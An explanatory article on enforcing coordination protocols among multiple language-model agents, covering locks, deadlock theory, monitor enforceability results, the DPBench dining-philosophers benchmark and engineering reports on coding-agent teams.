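# Enforcing coordination among language-model agents at runtime: prompts, topology monitors and mediators

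## Shared resources, deadlock and three ways to enforce a protocol

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action and other software carries it out. Developers now often run several agents at once on one job. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists coding products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor that work this way, and one system, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred agents. When agents work on the same files, database or servers, they need a coordination protocol, which is a set of rules about which agent may use each resource and when it must wait for another.

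Operating systems and databases have relied on protocols of this kind for more than half a century. The new difficulty is that the parties are language models, which follow instructions only most of the time, so the protocol has to be enforced. Designs differ considerably in what enforces it.

### How agents come to share state

A model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains how that text leads to action. The developer specifies the available operations and their inputs. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, then ordinary code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to generate its next output. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Any enforcement has to happen in the code that handles these requests, because every read and write passes through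 it, and it can run a request, refuse it, delay it or do something else instead.

Agents that share resources run into trouble for two reasons. First, an agent's conversation only grows, so a file's contents stay in it as they were when the agent read the file. Lyu and colleagues point out that the agent treats that version as current until it rereads the file or a program notifies it of the change. Second, models are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put a model's thinking time at seconds to minutes and a tool call at milliseconds. While one agent thinks, another can change the same file several times.

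Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency errors, long familiar from programs that run at the same time. They are probably right about agents that edit common files. It is harder to know what share of all failures this explains, because the figures they cite come from broad categories such as "inter-agent misalignment", which may include other kinds of error. They also accept that agents with separate inputs face less of this risk.

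### Two agents and two files

Suppose a small program has two files. `utils.py` holds helper functions, and `main.py` calls them. Agent A has to rename one helper, and agent B has to add a parameter to another. Each agent must change `utils.py` and then the matching calls in `main.py`.

Without locks, both agents can read both files before either writes. A then writes back `utils.py` with the new name. B's copy has the new parameter but still has the old name, so when B writes it back, A's change disappears. Neither agent gets an error. Programmers call this a lost update. If A then writes `main.py` last, the program breaks, because it calls a function by a name that `utils.py` no longer contains. A concurrent run is serializable if it ends as if the agents had run one after another in some order. This run is not serializable, because either order would have produced a working program.

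*S-Bus* (2026), which describes a software layer for shared agent state, defines the error as follows. Two agents read a piece of state at version *v*, and both commit changes that expect version *v*, without the second agent rereading the state after the first commit. One remedy is to reject any commit whose expected version is out of date. The agent whose commit is rejected then has to redo its thinking.

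The other remedy is a lock, a marker that lets only one agent at a time use a resource. Contention occurs when an agent tries to use a resource that another already holds. If each agent locks both files before reading them and keeps the locks until its last write, neither can overwrite the other's work. Databases do this systematically and call it two-phase locking. Other agents may have to wait minutes for a file because the agent holding the lock keeps it while thinking.

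Now suppose A locks `utils.py` first, because its job starts there, while B starts from the calls and locks `main.py` first.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes the lock on `utils.py` | |
| 2 | | takes the lock on `main.py` |
| 3 | asks for `main.py` and waits for B | |
| 4 | | asks for `utils.py` and waits for A |

After step 4 neither agent can move. This is a deadlock, a state in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. Whether it happens depends on the order of the four lock requests. Four of the six possible orders end in deadlock, and the other two are safe because one agent gets both locks before the other asks for any. In an ordinary program the gap between taking one lock and asking for the next may be microseconds, so the bad orders can be rare and testing can miss them. A language-model agent may think between the two requests, which lengthens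 the gap and makes deadlock more likely.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in a protocol that a language model had written. A developer agent could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. They write that adding locks without a discipline for using them replaces races with deadlocks.

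One could tell each agent to release its locks and retry whenever a request is refused. But A and B may then both release their locks, start over and collide at the same point repeatedly. This is called livelock, where the agents keep acting but the work never advances. Course notes from Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2026) recommend a random delay before each retry, which makes a long run of collisions unlikely but not impossible.

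### The conditions for deadlock, and how a fixed order removes one

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, identified four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can occur:

1. Mutual exclusion: tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need.
2. Wait for: tasks keep what they already hold while they wait for more.
3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder by force.
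4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain of tasks in which each holds something that the next one is asking for.

All four conditions for deadlock are present in the table above. Removing any one of them makes deadlock impossible, so a system's designer has to choose which to remove. Mutual exclusion has to stay as long as agents are editing. To remove the wait-for condition, a system can make every task request all its resources at once. Coffman and colleagues warn that some of those resources may then sit unused for long periods. This approach is also hard for an agent, which often discovers which files it needs only as it works. Making a task release everything after a refusal suits resources whose state is easy to save and restore, which is not true of a live server halfway through a change.

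The circular wait is usually the easiest to remove. Every resource gets a number, and a task may request only resources numbered higher than those it holds. If a circle formed anyway, agent 1 would hold resource r₁ and wait for r₂, agent 2 would hold r₂ and wait for r₃, and so on until agent *n* held rₙ and waited for r₁. The rule would then require r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ < r₁, which is impossible. With the two files in alphabetical order, both agents must ask for `main.py` first. The second to ask waits without holding either file, so the other can finish. Stanford University's *CS111 Lecture Notes* call this the most common approach in operating systems.

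Acquiring locks in a fixed order has limits for agents. An agent that holds `utils.py` and then finds it needs `main.py`, which comes earlier in the order, must release its lock and start again. Lock ordering also can't stop an agent from waiting forever for a message from another agent that has already finished its work, because no lock is involved.

Lock ordering is also a rule that somebody has to apply. Coffman and colleagues saw two ways to do this: build the constraint into the system, so that no task can violate it, or insist that programs follow it as a convention. In their example, which mixes the two, one component of IBM's OS/360 acquired storage, devices and data sets for each job step in a fixed order. This prevented certain deadlocks between job steps, but programs could still create a circular wait among themselves by using, or misusing, the system's queueing commands.

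### Who carries out the operation

There are at least three ways to enforce a protocol among language-model agents. They differ in who carries out the coordination operations and what happens if the model gets one wrong. A coordination operation is sending or receiving a message, or taking or releasing a shared resource, as opposed to an agent's work on its task. The step order is the sequence in which an agent must carry out its coordination operations.

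Under prompt-only control, the agent issues the operation itself, and the protocol exists only in its instructions. The prompt tells B to lock `main.py` before `utils.py`, but if B asks for `utils.py` first, no program checks the request against the rule, and the request takes effect. Yang and colleagues say that such prompts, including ones that ask for a consistent order of acquisition, offer "limited and brittle guarantees". Such prompts are still in everyday use. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, notes that agent teams do not give each teammate a separate copy of the files, and tells users to divide the work so that each teammate owns different files.

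A topology monitor leaves each operation to the agent but checks it against the topology before it takes effect. The topology is the declared list of agents, shared resources and message channels, with the labels allowed on each channel. If B sends a message on a channel it doesn't have, or asks for a lock that isn't on the list, the monitor rejects the operation and B has to try something else. But the topology doesn't specify the order of operations. In the two-file example, both agents may use both locks, so the monitor allows all four steps that lead to the deadlock. Xia and colleagues, who built a monitor of this kind, state that it does not enforce step order.

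A mediator is a program that controls all access to shared resources. It performs operations for the agents, and can delay, reorder or undo them. When agent B asks to edit a file, the mediator decides which locks to take and when, then takes them for B, so B cannot take them in the wrong order. The model can still make a bad edit or ask for the wrong thing.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

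How much checking can achieve in principle depends on the kind of property being checked. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper proves that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

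Mutual exclusion is a safety property. Freedom from deadlock is too, because a deadlock sets in at a definite moment, after which the run can't recover. Termination, freedom from starvation (each agent keeps making progress) and freedom from livelock are liveness properties. Two agents that have collided fifty times might still get through on the next attempt, so an experimenter who watches a run and reports a livelock has normally applied a cut-off.

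Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation occurs at a definite point and can't be repaired afterward. A monitor has access only to the steps taken so far. It can't allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program might end before they come. It must also make any rejection after a finite number of steps, so each violation has to be detectable at a definite point.

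In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because a seller who stops breaks no rule. Similarly, a monitor can refuse B's write to `main.py` while A holds the lock. But if A's model outputs that its job is done and A stops without releasing the lock, A has taken no forbidden step and B keeps waiting.

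A monitor for agents would more likely return an error than shut the agent down. Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of stopping it does not expand what monitors can enforce. The program, here the model, still has to take the next step.

Schneider's result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and a topology monitor enforces far less. Schneider's monitors may have memory. One of his examples forbids sending any message after reading a file, so the monitor must remember whether a read has occurred. A bare list of permitted operations cannot express that rule, or the rule that `main.py` comes before `utils.py`. Both are safety properties, so a monitor that tracked each agent's past steps could enforce them.

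A monitor can get past this limit if it can do more than watch and refuse. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf can enforce some liveness properties as well. A mediator has powers of this kind. It can release the lock of an agent that has stopped, or run a delayed request when its turn comes. But it can insert only steps it can work out, and it can't work out how to finish A's half-done renaming.

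### Three things called a guarantee

Writers on these systems use "guarantee" for claims of different strengths. The strongest is that an error is impossible by construction. If only a mediator can write to `main.py`, and it serves one agent at a time, then no output of the model can make two writes overlap. This guarantee depends on the mediator's code being correct and on agents having no other way to write to the file. Schneider warned that a rule about sending messages works only if the rule's author has found every way of sending one, including those buried deep in the system. An agent with a general command line may well have another way to write to a file.

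Proofs about a protocol hold under stated assumptions and usually come from model checking, in which a program searches every state the protocol can reach within set bounds. Xia and colleagues' checker covers every interleaving of the agents' steps and every choice the protocol leaves open, with a default limit of three waiting messages per channel. *S-Bus* reports an exhaustive search of 20,763,484 states for three agents and a reduced search for four. These proofs cover only the protocol as written, so a deadlock that the checker ruled out can still occur if an agent departs from the written steps and nothing stops it.

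*S-Bus* reports no corruption of the type it counts in 884,110 commits, and Xia and colleagues recorded no lock violations under their topology monitor in 432 runs with each of two models. By the usual rule of thumb, zero events in *n* independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which for 432 runs is 0.7%. Those runs repeat 48 tasks, so they are not fully independent, and they don't show what would happen with a different model or a new kind of task. The design of the locks in Xia and colleagues' system is stronger evidence than the count, because the locks block and an agent cannot take one that another holds. Prompt-only control has no such mechanism, so although its protocol may be proved correct, only counting runs can show whether the agents will follow it.

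## Prompts alone: language models and the dining philosophers

A test of prompt-only control needs a task in which poor coordination causes failure and which has a known solution. Edsger Dijkstra set one in 1965 as a student exam question about computers competing for tape drives. Tony Hoare later gave it its present name, the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain, so each waits for a neighbor and nobody eats. This is the same deadlock as in the two-file example, but with five agents and five locks.

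*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. It is close to a benchmark that Yang and colleagues call for, which would measure how agents behave without explicit concurrency control. The program running the game does impose some control, since it prevents two agents from holding the same fork at once, but it leaves the order in which agents take forks to the models.

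### The rules of the game

All five agents run on the same model. At each step, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats, then the program puts the forks back and the agent is hungry again. Each agent sees its own state, its meals so far, and whether its two adjacent forks are free. By default, it has no memory of earlier steps.

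In simultaneous play, all agents choose from the same snapshot of the table, and the program then carries out their choices together. If two agents grab the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential play, agents choose one at a time, and each sees the results of earlier choices. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. It ends early if every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork, which the benchmark counts as a deadlock.

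Only two arrangements meet that definition: everyone holds the left fork, or everyone holds the right. Agents that tend to make the same choice are therefore more likely to reach one of them. If each agent independently grabs left with probability 0.8 and right otherwise, the chance that all five choose the same side on the first step is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, and it rises to 100% if they always grab left.

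### Deadlock under the default prompt

The default prompt explains the game and instructs the agents to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's meals and share them fairly, but it suggests no strategy. The table gives the results for five agents without messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Runs per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
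|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0.446 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34.2–74.2) | 0.455 | 60% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48.1–85.5) | 0.437 | 25% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.271 | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.303 | 0% (0–11.4) |

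In simultaneous play, agents acting at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although their interval overlaps GPT-5.2's. The random agents also ate more per step than Llama or Gemini. The intervals are too wide to rank models with similar results, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is clear.

A transcript in an earlier version of the paper shows how agents end up making the same choice. Three GPT-5.2 agents each found both forks free and grabbed the right one first, citing the value of a "consistent order". The textbook remedy is to rank the forks themselves in a consistent order. These agents ranked left and right instead, and if everyone takes the right fork first, they deadlock.

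In sequential play, Claude deadlocked in 60% of runs and Grok in 25%, even though coordination should be easier when each agent can react to what the others have just done. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to both models waiting by default, often enough to stall the table. That explanation doesn't quite fit the stated definition of deadlock, because an agent that has only waited holds no fork. The count may include tables that merely stalled. But Gemini and random play produced fewer meals per step than Claude in this mode (0.057 and 0.048 against 0.078) and had no recorded deadlocks, so it isn't clear how the benchmark classifies slow tables.

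### Deadlocks that agents might have escaped

Even in simultaneous play, the count probably includes states from which agents could have recovered. The benchmark stops the episode once everyone holds one fork, on the assumption that nobody will release theirs. But release is one of the four actions, and if a single agent released its fork, a neighbor could eat. If the random agents choose evenly among the four actions, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the five would release on the next step.

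Language models may do worse than that. Copies that all grabbed at once may also all release at once and then grab again, which would be livelock. The episodes end too soon to show whether they would. The published rates are best read as how often agents reach the dangerous state, which is an upper limit on how often they would stay stuck in it.

The measure also depends on the size of the table, because more agents make a complete circle less likely even if no agent coordinates any better. Under the 80% assumption used above, the chance that everyone picks the same side on the first step is 52% with three agents, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The results follow the same pattern. In the earlier version, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of runs with three agents and 25% with five. Gemini's rate fell from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten, and random play led to no deadlocks with ten.

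### What brought Gemini's rate down

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the prompt and the communication between agents, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash in simultaneous play. Fairness in the table runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means all agents ate equally often. The last column gives the number of model calls for all agents combined.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
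| None (default prompt) | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0.830 | 5 |
| Goals removed | 100% (83.9–100) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 5 |
| Ordering rule | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 | 0.409 | 5 |
| Randomized timing | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 | 0.512 | 5 |
| Reasoning about the others | 5% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 | 0.623 | 5 |
| One message round | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 | 0.882 | 5 |
| Three message rounds | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 | 0.692 | 20 |
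| Five message rounds | 5% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 | 0.641 | 30 |
| Ten agents | 10% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 | 0.660 | 10 |

The ordering rule produced the most meals of any remedy at a table of five. Even-numbered agents take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left, and an agent whose first fork is unavailable waits. Two pairs of neighbors therefore compete for the same first fork. One agent in each pair is left holding no fork, which prevents a full circle of agents each holding one fork and waiting for the next. The ordering prompt also omits the list of goals, so its closest comparison is the prompt with the goals removed. Agents deadlocked in all 20 runs without the rule and in none with it.

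But the rule prevents only deadlock, not starvation, and two of the five agents apparently never ate. Working through the game by hand, with every agent obeying the rule, gives 22 meals in 30 steps, divided 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0. These totals exactly reproduce the published throughput and fairness scores. Each agent with no meals shares its first fork with a lower-numbered neighbor, and the neighbor wins every tie.

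Under the randomized-timing prompt, agents sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork, and act once they have waited a long time. The prompt also eliminated deadlocks, but throughput was slightly lower than with random play. This may be partly because agents without memory can't tell how long they have been waiting.

The prompt to reason about the others has each agent predict its neighbors' actions before choosing its own. It also suggests waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of prediction from that of the hint.

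Memory made no detectable difference to the deadlock rate. Agents that could see their last three steps deadlocked in 85% of runs, and agents that could see their last five deadlocked in 90%.

### Talking before acting

A single round of messages didn't help because an agent writes its message in the same output as its action, so neighbors read it one step later, after the action has happened. Llama's deadlock rate was higher with messages (93.3%) than without them (76.7%). In the earlier version, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 25% to 65%, while Claude's and Grok's barely changed.

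With several rounds, agents exchange messages before anyone acts, so they have a chance to settle on different moves. With three rounds, none of the 20 runs deadlocked, but each agent made three extra model calls before every action. At the reported throughput, this meant about 36 calls per meal, compared with about 7 under the ordering rule. Five rounds required about 56 calls per meal, and one run still deadlocked.

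The agents did not reliably do what they had announced: in the multi-round runs, actions matched stated intentions 76.2% of the time. If all five agents announce an action and each keeps to it independently at that rate, all five do so on only about 26% of steps. The absence of deadlock therefore doesn't show that agents made agreements and kept them. Discussion may prevent deadlock just by making their choices less alike. A plan for changing a live database would need agents to follow it, because an agent that departs from it can do damage without causing a deadlock.

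### What twenty clean runs can establish

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for clean records comes from a short calculation. If the true deadlock rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no deadlock in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 20 runs, the exact formula gives 13.9% and the approximation gives 15%. The interval in *DPBench* uses a slightly different method and reaches 16.1%.

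A remedy that fails once in 20 runs on average has a 36% chance of producing 20 clean runs. The results therefore can't show that the ordering rule is safer than the prompt to reason about the others, which failed once. An experimenter would need about 300 clean runs to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. The improvement over the default prompt is clear, since 27 of 30 runs with that prompt deadlocked.

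The evidence for the ordering rule goes beyond its clean record. Throughput was identical across all 20 runs and matched what perfect obedience would produce, so in about 3,000 decisions, no departure from the rule changed the outcome. However, the agents faced the same few positions repeatedly, with a short prompt, no other work and no reason in the game to break the rule. An agent may be less dependable an hour into a programming job, when the locking rule is far back in a long conversation.

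The results are also hard to attribute to specific wording, because the paper describes its prompts inconsistently. The main text and the printed prompts differ on what the "symmetry-breaking" prompt (the one with randomized timing) contains, how neutral the default goal is, and who receives messages. The printed prompts are the better guide, since Hasan and BusiReddyGari present them as verbatim copies. The printed default prompt already warns of deadlock and explains what it is, so the 90% rate comes from agents that had been told what to avoid.

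### Why identical agents need a label

The ordering rule works because it refers to the agents' numbers, which differ from one agent to another. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in a different game. Two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to collect eight targets, acting simultaneously and without messages. In the version that resembles competition for locks, an agent collects a target only if the other doesn't choose it on the same step. An episode succeeds only if the pair collects all eight.

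Yuan and colleagues' prompt has each agent work out whether the targets need dividing and how, then take the share that belongs to its label. With sampling randomness turned off (temperature 0), agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised success to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. When leader and follower agents were given an ordinary prompt instead of the reasoning prompt, they completed no episodes in one of the game's three scenarios, also at temperature 0.

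Randomness did not substitute well for labels. At the highest temperature tested, agents with identical descriptions succeeded only 11.3% of the time. This is partly because two agents drawing from the same probability distribution over *K* targets collide with probability at least 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. The best possible chance of clearing eight targets in the minimum four steps is therefore 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. The agents had ten steps, so they could still succeed after some collisions, but they collided far too often.

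Predicting the other agent helped less than it had in *DPBench*. Labeled agents prompted to predict the other agent succeeded in 72.7% of episodes, and their predictions were right only about 30% of the time in this version of the game. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar pattern in other games. Copies of a model did well when they had to make the same choice but tended to duplicate each other when they had to differ, because knowing that they shared an identity gave them no way to decide who should do what.

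In principle, agents need some source of difference to coordinate. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, explain that identical agents without randomness provably miss the best joint outcome in some games. One solution is for each agent to generate a random string of bits and share it in a single round of messages. If the strings are all different, sorting them by a fixed rule puts the agents in order. A developer who controls the prompts can simply number the agents, which avoids the round of messages and can't produce a tie.

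### Newer models at the same table

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested later models on a modified version of the game. Agents acted one at a time, in an order shuffled each round, and each episode lasted five rounds. With five agents and 30 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%.

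These rates can't be compared with the simultaneous results in *DPBench* to measure progress, because taking turns removes much of the difficulty. The new prompt also tells agents to eat as many meals as possible and no longer mentions fairness or the group's total. The study does show that newer models still deadlock when they can see the current state of their forks, but it didn't test an ordering rule on them.

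It also shows why a low deadlock rate may mean little. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 16.7% of runs, but its agents never ate a meal. It still got a combined score of 0.827, close to Grok's 0.848, because most of the score came from avoiding deadlock. Claude's agents ate about 2.6 meals per episode, out of a possible five, since taking each fork and eating all use up turns. Training Qwen3-14B on the combined score didn't help in the one run that Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried. The model's deadlock rate rose from 86.7% to 90%, and its agents ate less.

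### Knowing the protocol and keeping to it

Lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. When Xia and colleagues had a model write a single protocol for seven philosophers, it produced a correct ordering of the forks on its first attempt. Writing one protocol for everybody is easier than having five separate agents arrive at compatible choices, and a shared prompt removes the need for them to do so on their own. On this reading, *DPBench* is encouraging, because a few lines of text took a table from almost always deadlocking to no deadlocks in 20 runs, with no extra model calls.

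In these runs, only the model's compliance with the ordering rule prevented deadlock, because the program would have let an agent take any free fork, even in violation of the rule. In the earlier version of *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that agents making simultaneous decisions may need external mechanisms such as locks, arbiters or enforced turns. Their later prompt results weaken the case for these mechanisms in a short, simple game played by one model. But the results don't bound how often an agent will break the rule in longer work, where a single violation may be enough to block every other agent.

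## Locks that coding agents manage themselves

Teams of coding agents already do the longer work that *DPBench* leaves out. They run for days on one project, and each agent has to find a task that no other agent is doing. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and Anthropic both sell coding agents and have published engineering reports on how their teams of agents coordinated. The companies changed several things at a time and ran no controlled comparisons, so the reports are good evidence that certain failures occur but weak evidence of what fixed them.

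### Twenty agents and one shared file

In January 2026, Lin described Cursor's first design in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Agents of equal standing coordinated through a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

Agents held locks too long or did not release them. Some failed while holding a lock, some tried to acquire a lock they already held, and some updated the file without taking the lock. Even when locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

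That last figure gives a rough estimate of how long agents held the lock. If each task takes an agent time *T*, and the agent holds the lock for time *h* of it, the team can finish at most one task every *h*, while an agent working alone finishes one every *T*. The team therefore can't do the work of more than *T*/*h* agents, regardless of its size. A ceiling of two or three would mean that each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, assuming nothing else slowed the team. Changing a line in a status file takes milliseconds, so the agents were probably reasoning while they held the lock.

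An agent could write to the file without holding the lock because nothing connected the two. Programmers call such a lock advisory, since it restrains only agents that request it. A simple lock also causes a deadlock when an agent requests it while already holding it, because the agent then waits for itself to release it.

### Rejecting stale writes

Cursor then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This is the version check from the two-file example, which database designers call optimistic concurrency control. The check is part of the write, so an agent can't forget it, and there is no lock to release. Recovering from a failed write is also easy with a task list, because the agent only has to reread the list and choose again. Lin found this approach simpler and more robust than locking.

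But the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish, and work churned for long periods without progress, which is close to livelock. A version check can't prevent this because finishing the project is a liveness property, and the check only enforces a safety property that the small changes don't violate.

Cursor's third design gave agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each completed a task without coordinating with other workers, then pushed their changes to the shared code. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Agents organized this way spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports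 that hundreds of workers pushed to the same branch with few conflicts.

Lin credits the new design with solving most of the coordination problems. That may be right, but the design introduced the roles and the fresh starts together, so their effects are hard to separate. Lin also found that prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them, which suggests that much of the workers' coordination still depended on instructions.

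Two other papers give some support for hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, tested agents in four simulated settings where each user had a separate agent. Group outcomes were worse in all four than when one agent served everyone. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results.

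For group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues instead blocked each agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. This fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. The block enforces the order of steps whether or not the model cooperates. Unlike Cursor's agents, which all worked toward one goal, these agents served different users.

### Claiming a task through Git

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a team of 16 agents with no planner. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the compiler came to 100,000 lines. Each agent had its own copy of the project and exchanged changes through a shared repository managed by Git, a program that records versions of files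 and merges changes from different copies.

To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simplified version of the steps:

1. The agent writes its name in the task's file and commits the file, which records it in the agent's own copy.
2. It pulls the other agents' latest commits, then pushes its own to the shared repository.
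3. It does the task, commits the result and pulls again to merge the others' changes.
4. It deletes the file, commits the deletion and pushes.

If two agents claim the same task at once, Git accepts the push that arrives first and rejects the other because it comes from a copy that lacks the newest commit. The second agent then has to pull, and Git reports a conflict because the two versions of the file contain different names. If the files were identical, Git would merge them without a conflict, and both agents could proceed as if they held the task.

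Carlini writes that Git's synchronization forces the second agent to pick a different task, but Git only forces it to deal with the conflict. The agent could keep its own name in the file and push again, and Git would accept the result. Carlini reports no case of this, but avoiding it depended on the model.

In UT Austin's own variant, a script, rather than the agent, manages the claims. The script claims a task by creating a directory, which the operating system either does or refuses in a single step. If the claim succeeds, the script starts the agent. When the agent exits, the script moves the claim to a folder of finished tasks, so the agent can't forget to release it. But an agent may exit with the work half done, so the script also needs to test the result. Another program in the slides merges nothing until every agent's tests pass.

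### Task lists and databases

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which a lead agent creates a task list and teammates work through it. The software locks a file while a teammate claims a task, so two teammates can't take the same one. It also refuses claims on a task until every task it depends on is complete. The software therefore enforces the order of whole tasks, but not the order of the file edits agents make while doing them.

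*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team of agents at Anthropic, in which one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a Postgres database, which groups operations into transactions that each take effect completely or not at all.

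A transaction protects only the operations an agent puts inside it. An agent can safely claim a task with a single command that assigns the task only if the task has no owner. If the agent instead looks up the owner first and then writes its own name in a separate, unconditional command, it can overwrite a claim that another agent made in between.

In Anthropic's early attempts at the proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The company solved this with a platform called Prove2Me, which tracked the unproved statements and kept each one in its own file. The 1,000-agent run didn't use the platform, but it also had a newer model, many more agents and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work, so it's unclear which of these made the platform unnecessary.

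The table separates the rules that a program enforces in each design from those that depend on the model.

| Design | A program enforces | The model has to |
|---|---|---|
| Lin: locks | One holder at a time | Take the lock before writing and release it afterward |
| Lin: version check | No write after an out-of-date read | Choose work that advances the project |
| Carlini: lock files | No push from an out-of-date copy | Give up a contested task and delete its own lock file |
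| Anthropic: Claude Code | One claimant per task, and no claim before dependencies are complete | Mark tasks as completed and stay within its own files |
| Martin: database | All-or-nothing transactions | Write safe claims and log finished work |

### Forgotten releases

Claiming a task is easy to automate because it is a single step that either succeeds or fails, but releasing it depends on whether the work is finished, which is often a matter of judgment. According to Anthropic, a known limitation of Claude Code is that teammates sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on them. Anthropic suggests that the user check the work and update the status by hand, or have the lead nudge the teammate. By Schneider's result, a monitor that only blocks forbidden steps can't make a teammate mark a task as completed.

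Developers can narrow the gap with hooks, which are programs that Claude Code runs at set moments. One kind runs when a teammate is about to go idle and can keep it working, so a developer could use it to catch tasks still marked as in progress. Another runs when a teammate marks a task as completed and can block the change, for instance if tests fail. This guards against the opposite error, where a task is released too early and other agents build on unfinished work.

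Agents can also stop running while they hold a lock. One of Carlini's agents accidentally killed the loop that kept it running. The lock file then stays until somebody deletes it. A program could make locks expire, but a model's thinking time varies so much that it is hard to set a limit that won't take the lock from an agent that is still working or keep the others waiting for one that has failed.

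### Separate copies and the merge

Carlini and Martin both gave each agent its own working copy of the project, so no agent waits for a file or overwrites another's version while working. Conflicts appear later, when the agents merge their changes.

Git merges two copies by comparing each with the version they both started from. In the two-file example, agent A's new name and agent B's new parameter are in different helpers, so Git would normally keep both changes. If both agents had changed the same line, Git would report a conflict. Carlini found that such conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them. Cursor created an integrator role to resolve conflicts and control quality, then dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

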